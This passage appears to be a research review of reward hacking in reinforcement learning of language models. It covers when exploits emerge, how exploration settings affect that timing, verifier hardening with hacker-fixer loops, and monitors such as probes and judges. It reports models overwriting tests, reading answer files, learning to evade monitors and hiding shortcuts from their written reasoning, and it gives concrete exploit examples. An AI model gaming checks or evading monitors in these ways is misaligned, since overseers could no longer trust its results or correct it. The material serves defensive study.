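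These abilities came before frequent hacking, but not necessarily before the first hack. In the sorting example, the model was already hacking at step 40, long before it could reliably explain how exploits work. Rewards for early hacks may have helped it learn this, so the order of events doesn't show that understanding came first and caused the hacking. A separate test suggests that the abilities do contribute to hacking. Removing the corresponding directions from the model's activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and reduced ordinary coding accuracy only from 61% to 59%.

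The abilities also helped to predict hacking. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those that scored high on the three abilities had a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with about 5% for those that scored low. Checkpoints with similarly low hack rates can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to a takeover by the exploit.

Once an exploit has spread, training without the flaw may not remove what the model has learned about it. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues replaced the flawed tests with complete ones. The hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's scores on the three abilities hardly changed. After 80 steps, they brought the flawed tests back, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The second climb was faster partly because it began with hacks in 3% of rollouts, far above the rate at which exploits usually begin.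 A fairer comparison would start the first climb at 3% too.

### When an agent remembers the exploit

Training takes many updates to amplify an exploit, but an agent with a memory can repeat one immediately. Roth and colleagues had models play Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle, in series of ten games. The models could remember earlier games, and a file on the simulated computer contained the answer. Three models, GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 series. Two other models never hacked in this setting.

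The models often played several games before they first opened the file, but almost always opened it again in later games. Some of this may reflect differences between models, since a model that cheats once is probably more inclined to cheat in general. But a model that remembers earlier games also doesn't need to search, because it already knows where the file is and that it contains the answer.

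The same thing could happen within a single training rollout if it contains many subtasks with the same flaw. An agent that finds the exploit early could use it on all the remaining subtasks, so a rollout that would otherwise contain one exploit could contain dozens before the policy's parameters change.

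## Does more exploration bring reward hacks sooner?

Exploration pressure could make reward hacks appear sooner by helping the model find exploits, or later by helping it find honest solutions that compete with them. Researchers have directly tested how the number of rollouts and the order of tasks affect this timing. Claims about entropy and novelty bonuses are based mostly on calculation.

### More rollouts per prompt

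The largest test is SimHack (October 2026), in which Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems. The 325 runs covered 33 recipes and produced more than 19 million rollouts. All but 20 runs had the loophole that lets the model define its own run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and a solution only had to pass those to earn full marks. A solution in these 20 runs counts as a hack if it passes every example but no other test, for instance by returning stored answers to the examples.

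Deng and colleagues compared 16, 32 and 64 rollouts per problem, with 16 problems per step. Onset (the first step at which half the rollouts are hacks) came earlier with more rollouts, which they attribute to the better chance of sampling a rare hack.

The size of the effect is hard to estimate because repeated runs of the same recipe differ so much. Deng and colleagues ran each of the main recipes ten times with the larger model. When they used five of a recipe's runs to predict the median onset of the other five, the typical error was 40% with 32 rollouts and 22% with 64. Comparing only one run of each recipe could easily put the recipes in the wrong order.

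This is one reason they built a simulator. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other response, and learns from real runs how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on the others. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they predicted the median onset of hacking in the larger model with an average error of 11%, compared with 24% for predictions from five real runs.

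### Sooner in steps or in samples?

A run with 64 rollouts per problem draws 1,024 samples per step, while one with 16 draws 256. The larger run therefore starts reward hacking after fewer samples only if it takes less than a quarter as many steps. Deng and colleagues report onset only in steps, so their result doesn't establish that the larger run needs fewer samples.

A rough calculation suggests that larger groups don't bring hacks in fewer samples. The first hack takes the same number of samples to appear on average, however they are divided into steps. Amplifying hacks after that takes more samples with larger groups. In the earlier simplified model, with a single logit for hacking, GRPO's average push towards hacks that make up 0.09% of rollouts is about twice as strong with 64 rollouts per problem as with 16. When hacks make up half of rollouts, it is barely stronger. For the same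 amplification, the larger run would therefore need between half as many steps and nearly as many, which means two to four times as many samples. The optimiser in these runs also rescales each update, so the figures are only a guide.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) provide evidence on how the sampling rate affects the wait for a reward hack. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, with a second language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, like a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they measured how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the 256 samples per step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start of training. A pattern that appears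 in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

In all 12 of the main runs where the model learned to exploit the judge, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. In only six of those runs was it also the pattern that fooled the judge most often. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as taking hold once its share of successful exploits had risen by at least five percentage points, a much lower threshold than one half. By then, the pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. The number of steps before a pattern took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, so doubling its starting rate roughly halved the number of steps.

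If a model needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to learn an exploit, larger batches would make the exploit appear after fewer updates, but not after fewer samples. Lyu and colleagues kept the batch size fixed, so they didn't test this. Under either explanation, a developer who raises the number of rollouts should expect hacks after fewer updates, but not necessarily after less computation.

The results also show how far exploration might have to raise the rate of a rare behaviour. The untouched starting model produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Even with a judge that accepted all of them, their combined exposure would be below 0.03, about 70 times lower than that of any pattern that took hold first. To make the patterns common enough, Lyu and colleagues had to add examples of them to the fine-tuning data. Runs from a starting policy without these examples showed no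 exploitation in 300 steps.

### Easy problems first

Training often starts with easy problems because they give a weak model some early successes. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, this order led to hacking sooner than many of the alternatives. They suggest this is because it concentrates the hard problems late in training, when few legitimate solutions compete with the hack.

Lyu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They ran 12 matched pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair on hard problems, which the starting model solved about 17% of the time, and the other on easy problems, which it solved about 76% of the time. Exploitation took hold only on the hard problems in seven pairs, and only on the easy problems in none. Some patterns never spread on the easy problems despite having three times the exposure of a pattern that took hold on the hard ones. An accepted exploit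 on a hard problem is often the only success in its group, and its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. Prime Intellect's hidden word also spread quickly when the stated task was too hard, but it did the same when the task was already solved.

Wong and colleagues' finding that extra easy problems can reduce hacking is compatible with this. Mixing easy problems in throughout training keeps honest successes in most batches, whereas an easy-first order uses up the easy problems early. Self-play continually changes the mix of easy and hard problems, and a proposer rewarded more for harder tasks may keep giving the solver tasks it rarely solves honestly.

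The order of the problems can also affect the measurement, because Deng and colleagues define onset by the share of hacks among the current step's rollouts. Suppose a policy hacks 60% of the time on hard problems and 20% on easy ones. A batch of hard problems would pass the threshold, while an evenly mixed batch, at 40%, would not. An easy-first run could then reach onset earlier than a mixed run, once it gets to the hard problems, even if its policy is no more inclined to hack. Measuring hacks on a fixed set of test problems would separate changes in the policy from changes in the batch.

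The same caution applies to the study's most striking result, that changing the order of training problems delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6%. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orders that it predicted would delay hacking, then compared them in real training with four standard orders (random, easy first, and the most or least hackable problems first). Before onset, the share of correct solutions without hacks was also 4.7% higher in relative terms under the chosen orders. Runs that never reached onset were counted as reaching it at the last step, so the true delay could be larger if there were any such runs. The chosen and standard orders used the same problems, so at least part of the risk comes from the order itself.

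### What an entropy bonus should do

The effect of an entropy bonus on hacks depends on which responses are rare. By the earlier filter result, a KL penalty alone preserves the ratio between the probabilities of accepted responses, but adding an entropy bonus changes it.

Let β be the weight of the KL penalty and α the weight of the entropy bonus. Each response then contributes

reward − β × (log new probability − log starting probability) − α × log new probability

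to the training objective, averaged over the policy's responses. Collecting the terms gives

reward + β × log starting probability − (α + β) × log new probability

At the best policy, this total is the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from a lower total to a higher one would improve the objective. Solving for the new probability gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(β/(α+β)) × e^(reward/(α+β))

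An accepted hack and an honest solution earn the same reward, so the second factor cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. This ratio, the odds of one against the other, equals the starting odds raised to the power β/(α+β). With no entropy bonus (α = 0), the power is 1 and the odds stay the same. When α equals β, the power is one half, so the new odds are the square root of the starting odds.

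| Hack to honest at the start | No entropy bonus | α = β | α = 3β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1,000 | 1 : 1,000 | 1 : 32 | 1 : 5.6 |
| 1 : 10 | 1 : 10 | 1 : 3.2 | 1 : 1.8 |
| 1,000 : 1 | 1,000 : 1 | 32 : 1 | 5.6 : 1 |

In the first row, the entropy bonus makes the hack about 30 times as common relative to the honest solution. In the last row, it does the same for the honest solution. The bonus raises the share of whichever response is rarer, whether that is the hack or the honest solution.

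The bonus also reduces the reward's effect. Suppose that, in the earlier case where the only accepted response is a hack that starts at 0.1%, all the failures count as one response. An entropy bonus equal to β then lowers the hack's final rate from 96% to 82% when β is 0.1, and raises it from 13% to 28% when β is 0.2. In this two-response case, the bonus always moves the hack's share towards one half but never past it, so it doesn't change whether hacks end up in the majority.

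Real hacks and honest solutions each come in many versions, and an entropy bonus rewards a policy for using more of them. Suppose the odds of a hack start at 1 to 1,000, with 100 equally likely hacks and 10,000 equally likely honest solutions. If α equals β, the odds rise only to 1 to 316. With a million honest solutions instead, the odds fall to about 1 to 3,200, even though hacks were already rarer. The bonus favours the kind of response whose individual versions are less likely at the start. An exploit that always uses the same few lines could therefore become less common relative to honest solutions that vary a lot.

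### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus changes the reward, so it can favour one of two responses that the verifier scores equally. If a hack earns d more novelty reward than an honest solution, the filter result implies that the hack's odds relative to that solution grow by a factor of e^(d/β). With β at 0.1 and d at 0.3, the factor is about 20, which turns odds of 1 to 1,000 into 1 to 50. If the honest solution is more novel, d is negative and the odds shift towards it. Adding an entropy bonus replaces β with α + β in the exponent, which makes the shift smaller.

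Many training runs have no KL penalty (β = 0). If they also have no entropy bonus, the ideal endpoint puts all the probability on the responses with the highest total reward. If one of two accepted responses stayed even slightly more novel than the other, the less novel one would end up with no probability. In practice training stops long before that point, and some bonuses fade as the hack becomes familiar.

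The bonus that Maniparambil and colleagues use doesn't fade, because its reference model is frozen. They average the surprisal of the 100 most surprising tokens in each correct response, then calculate how many standard deviations that average is from the mean for correct responses to the same prompt. An exploit that fooled the verifier would count as correct, so it could earn the bonus too. If seven legitimate solutions were equally surprising and one exploit was more surprising, the exploit would score 2.6 standard deviations above the mean before the score was capped.

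But if the exploit were the only accepted response in its group, there would be nothing to compare it with, so it would get no novelty advantage. Such a bonus would matter most on problems the model can already solve, where honest solutions would otherwise hold back a rare hack.

Capping a diversity reward limits its effect. Hu, Zhang and colleagues cap theirs because it is much easier to earn than the reward for correctness on hard problems. With a cap of 0.1 and β also at 0.1, the bonus could change the odds by at most a factor of e, or about 2.7.

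### Why real training only approximates the formulas

The formulas describe the final policy after unlimited training, but when a reward hack first appears depends on what happens during training. The formulas also use entropy over whole responses, while most practical methods act on one token at a time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe exploration from a higher temperature as broad but undirected.

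Raising the temperature has the same effect on a single choice as the entropy bonus. A temperature of 2 turns odds of 1 to 1,000 between two tokens into 1 to 32. But it also makes every other token in the response less reliable, which harms long responses most. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, each token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, and one mistake ruins the attempt. A solution of 1,000 tokens then succeeds 37% of the time, and an exploit of 50 tokens succeeds 95% of the time. If each choice is between one correct token and one mistaken one, raising the temperature to 1.2 cuts these figures to 4% and 85%. The true effect would be milder, because real models can correct many of their mistakes. But extra randomness could still favour short exploits over long solutions, even when it makes both less likely.

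Token-level randomness most helps a model find exploits that depend on one unlikely choice. If an exploit requires a plan spanning hundreds of tokens, randomness may disrupt the plan before it earns a reward.

### The nearest direct test

No published experiment seems to have varied the training temperature or a novelty bonus on a task with a known exploit and measured when hacking began. Deng and colleagues, for example, kept the temperature at 0.7 in every run.

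The closest evidence on this question comes from a test of an entropy bonus. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid puzzles into text and trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion parameters on four of them. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but it can also collect points by stepping on and off one tile. In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden tile. The agent receives a penalty for taking it only when a supervisor is present, but a hidden score counts the violation either way.

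Before training, the models scored poorly on both puzzles and showed no gap between the visible reward and the hidden score. They learned the exploits during training. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached a visible reward of about 22, while their hidden score stayed near zero. Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, saying the models settled on the nearest source of reward before trying the safe route or a full lap.

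In Çağatan and Zhao's test, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 left the exploits in place, and one of 0.1 made the output incoherent. They don't report whether the weaker bonus changed when the exploits appeared, so the test provides little evidence about onset. Prompting the model to consider unexplored areas delayed the unsafe route in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two didn't help either.

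In these puzzles the honest behaviour was the rare one, so the formula predicts that more entropy would help it. But more exploration might not have been enough. In Boat Race, a larger model that completed laps without any training earned a visible reward of 24, barely more than the exploit's 22. In Absent Supervisor, the forbidden route earns more reward when the supervisor is absent. Even if exploration found the honest behaviour, the reward would favour it only slightly in Boat Race and not at all in Absent Supervisor.

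### Randomness after training

Countdown-Code compares hacking rates at different sampling temperatures, but only after training had finished. Khalifa and colleagues sampled two trained models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, and at temperature 1. Before reinforcement learning, the first model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on examples that included some hacks. It hacked 96.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1. The second, a 3-billion-parameter model trained only by reinforcement learning, hacked about 60% of the time at both temperatures.

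The difference in the first model reflects how training had concentrated its probability on one exploit. In nearly all its hacks, it rewrote the test to return True. The second model changed the target number to match an expression it could compute, which requires a different edit for each puzzle. When a model already hacks most of the time, sampling more randomly makes other responses more likely, as the formula predicts for a common hack. Sampling from a trained model doesn't show whether a higher temperature during training would have led it to find the exploit sooner.

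### Runs that barely learned to hack

Exploration does not always produce hacks, even when a loophole is available. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight off-the-shelf models on Countdown-Code with reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit the loophole. The other six improved at the arithmetic.

The researchers then took the models that had resisted hacking and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every solution that passed the test, including some hacks that o4-mini had produced without being asked (fewer than 200, or about 1.2%). Several of the models then learned to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached peak hacking rates of 80–90%. Llama 3.1-8B still hardly hacked. In another experiment, with three small models and 2,000 examples each, raising the share of hacks from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start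 earlier. The fine-tuning data changed the outcome far more clearly than any exploration setting has in published tests.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a more persistent failure to get models to hack. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and hinted at the flaw in each problem description. It trained Qwen3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and varied the training settings, the mix of exploits and the number of attempts per problem. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all. In one example run, the gap between results on the flawed and secure tests grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and part of that gap came from buggy programs that passed the flawed tests without trying to exploit them.

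The Qwen models could find some of the exploits when told to look for them. After fine-tuning on 13 of the exploit types, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found about 35% of the other 13 with that instruction, but exploited fewer than 5% without it. GPT-OSS-20B also found about 35% with the instruction, and about 25% without it. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models are slow to generalize hacking from one problem to another.

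Yet Qwen3-4B hacks readily in the LeetCode environment. As in the multiplication experiment, the number of problems an exploit works on may explain the difference. Overwriting run_tests() works on all 992 LeetCode problems, while each of EleutherAI's exploits would work on about 29 if the group had divided its problems evenly among them. The two projects also differ in many other ways, so this explanation is an inference from an uncontrolled comparison. It suggests that extra exploration is more likely to speed up hacking when one flaw affects every training problem.

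### When honest solutions can compete

Exploration can delay a hack if it improves the honest alternative quickly enough. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. An unsupported "yes" always earned a fixed reward, even when wrong. A "no" earned a larger reward, but only if the model also gave a correct list of everything that does follow. On puzzles where the right answer is no, the model could therefore bluff with a "yes" or make an honest attempt that might fail.

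At the start, 77% of the model's lists were correct. In one experiment, a correct list earned 1.23 times as much reward as a bluff, so an honest attempt earned on average 95% as much as a bluff. The model needed to get 81% of its lists right for honest attempts to earn more. In all four runs, honest answers became rarer at first and then recovered, ending at 68–85%. In a control experiment, the program rewarded honest answers at random, at the starting success rate, so getting better at them earned nothing extra. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing.

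Honest attempts prevailed only because the model got better at them before bluffs replaced them. On harder puzzles, where an honest attempt was worth 92% as much as a bluff, none of the three runs recovered within 160 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov did not vary exploration, but their account implies that exploration could help here, because anything that keeps honest attempts in the sample for longer gives the model more time to improve at them.

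*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) shows the opposite situation, where honest attempts are too weak to compete with hacks. The team trained models to write CUDA kernels, low-level programs for graphics chips. The model receives a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and must write a faster one. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch version or wrapped its own code so that the PyTorch version would run if that code failed. Baronio and colleagues explain that when the model couldn't write a correct kernel, these hacks were probably the only responses with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforced them heavily.

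The scoring could reward copying more than writing a correct but slow kernel. In the project's published formula, a correct kernel earns 0.3 plus its speed relative to PyTorch. An undetected copy runs at about PyTorch's speed, so it would earn about 1.3, while a correct kernel that runs half as fast earns 0.8. Even after exploration found a working kernel, copying would still earn more until the model learned to make its kernels fast.

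Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model. It still cheated, though more subtly, by rewriting the easy operations and leaving the computationally heavy ones in PyTorch, so they gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's own functions. The case illustrates how hacks can be the only responses that earn reward when a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly. It doesn't measure that effect, because they don't report hack rates for the two models.

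More variety does not guarantee better honest solutions either. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) had models that were not trained for the task repeatedly improve solutions to five problems, such as packing circles into a square. Rejecting new candidates that were too similar to earlier ones generally increased variety but did not reliably improve the best solution. The models' parameters never changed, so the result concerns search, not training. But if extra variety does not produce better honest solutions, a hack faces no more competition from them than before.

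### Comparing finished models

Some evidence for a link between reinforcement learning and hacking comes from tests of fully trained models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on office-like computer tasks with shortcuts available, such as reading a file that contained the answers or inventing the output of a skipped step. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts on 0.6% of the tasks and DeepSeek-R1-Zero on 13.9%. The two share an architecture and pretraining data, but R1-Zero learned mainly through reinforcement and V3 mainly from examples.

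This comparison, which Thaman describes as observational, can't isolate the effect of exploration because the models differ in all their training after pretraining, including the data, the rewards and how long they reason before acting. Even if reinforcement learning accounted for the whole gap, the flaws in its rewards could matter more than the amount of exploration.

Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models exploited more often. The exploit rate rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increase for any one model with a low rate could be due to chance, but the increase across all models is consistent with the training experiments on difficulty.

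In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues examine a subtler kind of cheating. They show a model several trains, some heading east and some west, and ask for a rule that explains the difference, such as "trains with a red car go east". A weak verifier only checks whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A second verifier catches this by renaming the trains, so that a list of the old names fails while a real rule still works.

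GPT-5-mini gave no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 lists came from the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 from the harder half. More reasoning gives a model more room to search for a shortcut within one response, but these models had already finished training, so the figures don't show how exploration affects when reward hacking starts. Helff and colleagues found no lists from models trained without verifiable rewards, but that comparison mixes different model families and has the same weakness as Thaman's.

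Their training experiment is better controlled, because they trained two copies of one model with the same recipe and changed only the verifier. With the weak verifier, the gap between the verifier's score and the score after renaming opened midway through training and kept growing, while with the strict verifier the gap stayed near zero, even though both runs had the same exploration settings.

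## Can exploration be raised without spreading exploits?

Repairing the verifier before training is the most direct protection against exploits, as Helff and colleagues' training experiment suggests. During training, a developer can also lower the reward for suspicious rollouts or change how they affect the update.

### Paying a model to attack the verifier

Exploration that would spread an exploit during training can reveal it harmlessly if done beforehand. One simple method is fuzzing, in which a program feeds the verifier many wrong or malformed answers and records any that pass. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) applies fuzzing to RLVR verifiers, including code verifiers that run only the visible tests or accept printed output as proof that a program works.

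A language model can search more cleverly. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three frontier models 1,968 tasks for command-line agents and told them to pass each test without doing the task. The models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Some attempts passed by installing empty packages with the right names, others by running a dummy process, and others by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that prints the expected ones. Blocking any one of these exploits leaves the other two usable.

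Zhong and colleagues therefore repeat the search after every repair. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" edits the verifier to block it, and a "solver" attempts the task without exploits. They keep the edit only if the solver still passes. To save compute on one benchmark, they replaced the solver with a single reference solution, and the fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading compiled code along with the real exploits.

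In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first move grading into a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files, so the agent cannot edit the tests. They then run a similar loop with a fairly weak model and let stronger models attack the result. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts at 102 Terminal Bench tasks that passed.

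| Verifier | Honest attempts | Attacks | Attacks with the verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| Separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
| Sandbox and repeated repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |

Repeating the search was worthwhile. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 attacks and then repaired the verifier only once, with the same checks on the repair, 83.3% of attacks with visible code still succeeded.

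Some developers already use parts of this approach in training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading code in a separate environment and deleting later changes from each project's history, because those changes could reveal the solution. A judge model also examines patches that pass, and any it classifies as hacks get zero reward.

### What the search misses

Of 295 tasks that Opus 5 could exploit at first, 201 resisted three more attacks after the repairs, but three attacks are a weak test. An exploit that works in 5% of attempts has an 86% chance of being missed in three attempts and a 56% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 rollouts. A policy in training isn't instructed to cheat, so its exploit rate would usually start lower, but it also makes far more attempts.

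Some exploits are very hard to find without the verifier's code. KernelBench scores a GPU program by dividing a reference program's running time by the new program's. On one task, a hacker that could read the verifier slowed down the reference program and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick.

The search can also report flaws that do not exist. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), 28 of 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were actually the correct patch when the attacker had not seen that patch, compared with 4% when it had. Counts of hackable tasks also differ between studies. Zhong and colleagues list 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 as hackable and Zeng and colleagues list 47, although both report 3,632 successful attacks overall.

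A patch may block the wording of an exploit but leave its mechanism intact. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) extended training to 100 rounds in simulated rule systems, such as one for drug patents, and patched loopholes during the run. New loopholes kept accumulating, and later responses often used the same mechanism as earlier exploits while appearing to comply with the patches.

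A developer with limited time must also choose which flaws to repair, and the multiplication experiment showed how much that choice can matter. Lyu and colleagues tested a way to choose in four extra runs, blocking one pattern by rule and recording in advance which other pattern they expected the policy to exploit. Predictions that combined the judge's errors with the starting policy's habits were right in three runs, while those based on the judge's errors alone were right in none. The method can rank only patterns that someone has already listed.

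A developer can also plant flaws and record when a model uses them. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models that had finished training on four kinds of planted hack. The models used them in 17.2% of game series on average, but a model's behaviour with one kind did not predict its behaviour with another. For example, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 each exploited a planted bug in 28% of series, but GPT-5.4 read its opponent's secret instructions in 2.9% of series and GLM-5.1 did so in 60%. During training, a planted flaw could warn developers that a policy is learning to exploit flaws, but the policy could learn a real exploit without using the planted one.

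### Penalising suspected hacks

If flaws remain in the verifier, a *monitor* can check rollouts for hacks. The main testing ground for such monitors has become the LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues, where a model can overwrite run_tests(). The first experiments there used three runs of 200 steps for each method. They compared a perfect monitor, which had access to the real test results, with a *probe*, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, and a language model acting as judge, both of which are practical to use. The experiments either penalized a flagged rollout by as much as the reward for a correct solution or excluded it from the update.

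| Monitor | Flagged rollouts penalised | Flagged rollouts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% hacks after training | 79% hacks after training |
| Perfect | about 0% | 0.9% |
| Probe | 0% | one of three runs learned to hack |
| Judge | some protection | two of three runs learned to hack |

With the perfect monitor, both methods gave higher coding accuracy than training without the loophole. The judge was right only about half the time during training, and it flagged so many honest rollouts that coding accuracy fell under both methods. At equal monitor accuracy, discarding flagged rollouts gave coding accuracy about 2.3 percentage points higher than penalising them did.

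Simulated monitors with random errors show how accurate a monitor has to be. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15%. A passing solution earned 3.5, a wrong one in the right format earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, an average of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. The model still had an incentive to hack because this was more than the 0.5 for an honest failure.

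If the monitor also flags 10% of honest rollouts, an honest attempt that succeeds with probability s earns an average reward of 0.2 + 3s. Hacking then earns more on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time, which was roughly the starting model's average on the training problems. With a 70% accurate monitor, the threshold rises to 60%. A penalty of 4 would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1, below that for an honest failure, but would also take away more reward for each false alarm. At both accuracy levels, penalties reduced hacking more than discarding did, but also lowered coding accuracy more.

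By this arithmetic, an imperfect monitor works better when exploration finds honest solutions. Easier problems also help, even without a monitor. In a larger follow-up with ten runs per setup, Wong and colleagues used easier problems to raise the starting solve rate from 20% to 49%. The share of unmonitored runs that learned to hack fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average.

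### Learning to evade the monitor

The same follow-up, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, had much worse results with practical monitors. Most runs still learned to hack under a plain probe or judge penalty. Final coding accuracy was slightly higher than the untrained model's with the judge and slightly lower with the probe.

The difference from the first experiments is probably due largely to the probes' training data. The first probe was trained on hacks from the LeetCode environment, while the new one was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier LeetCode runs, it suppressed hacking in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones, but a developer can build such a probe only after seeing the exploit.

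The policy evaded the ordinary probe in two stages. It first moved towards kinds of hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Once hacking was common, the policy's activations also changed, so the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's activations. The policy learned this evasion even though the penalty was only a number added to the reward.

Hacks came with more justification when the policy was trained with the judge. The share followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature correlated only weakly with the judge's errors, so no single feature explains how hacks got past the judge. The learned habits also fooled judges the policy had never faced. In three runs, accuracy fell by 30 to 34 percentage points for three such judges, compared with 43 points for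 the judge used in training.

A weak penalty had almost no effect. Raising it suppressed more hacking but also increased the policy's incentive to evade the probe or judge. In the strongest setup, with twice the usual weight and a penalty proportional to the probe's or judge's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

Wong and colleagues then combined more sensitive monitors, easier problems and a stronger judge in two other environments. In one, the model writes short biographies and can raise its score by inventing facts. The improved judge setup cut the hack rate there by 86 percentage points, while the improved probe setup cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning. The conference abstract reports that improved monitors reduced hacking from 70–100% to zero, but the November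 version claims only a return to pre-training levels in some setups.

A detector might be harder to evade if it is trained against an opponent. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train one model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection, and a second network, the auditor, to recognise its exploits. They then train the real policy, multiplying each reward by a factor that shrinks towards zero as the auditor's suspicion score rises. For Llama-3.1-8B on coding tasks, this cut the rate of test-gaming from 56.9% to 18.4% and slightly raised the share of problems solved. Retraining the reward model on the same attacks cut gaming only to 32.3%. But the rate was still far above the 3.8% measured before reinforcement learning, and the auditor is no longer updated while the real policy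 trains, so a policy that explores widely can keep searching for exploits the auditor misses.

Some reward corrections work against exploration. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, study verifiers that check only formal constraints. When asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, one model passed with little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4." The researchers add a reward bonus when the response is about as likely under the starting model as that model's normal answers to the request without the constraints. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, while the bonus kept it at 4.59. However, constraint satisfaction rose from 27% to only 35% with the bonus, compared with 45% without it. Such a bonus favors responses close to what the starting model would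 normally write, so it works against a novelty bonus, which rewards moving away from them.

### A penalty can hide the behaviour it targets

A policy can avoid a penalty by no longer mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

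Wong and colleagues trained their model without written reasoning, so their penalties applied to its answers. They cite other work in which monitors that had access only to the outputs still led models to disguise their reasoning. Penalizing only the outputs may therefore reduce disguised reasoning without eliminating it. A fall in detected hacks is convincing only if an independent measure of hacking, such as one based on hidden tests, also falls.

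### Why discarding hacks is not enough

Discarding a hacked rollout seems safer than penalising it, because a hack left out of the update cannot receive an advantage, though this does not always prevent hacking. In Wong and colleagues' follow-up, discarding rollouts flagged by a probe prevented the shift in activations, but in some runs the model still learned hacks that the probe missed. In the first experiments, hacking rose slowly even with a perfect monitor.

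The reason is that the perfect monitor flagged a response as a hack only if it failed the real tests and passed the tests it had defined itself. Correct solutions that also defined their own run_tests() therefore stayed in the update, and their full reward reinforced overwriting the tests. As overwriting became more common, it also appeared in responses with wrong solutions. Discarding those responses removed their reward but did not make overwriting less likely, whereas a penalty directly discourages it.

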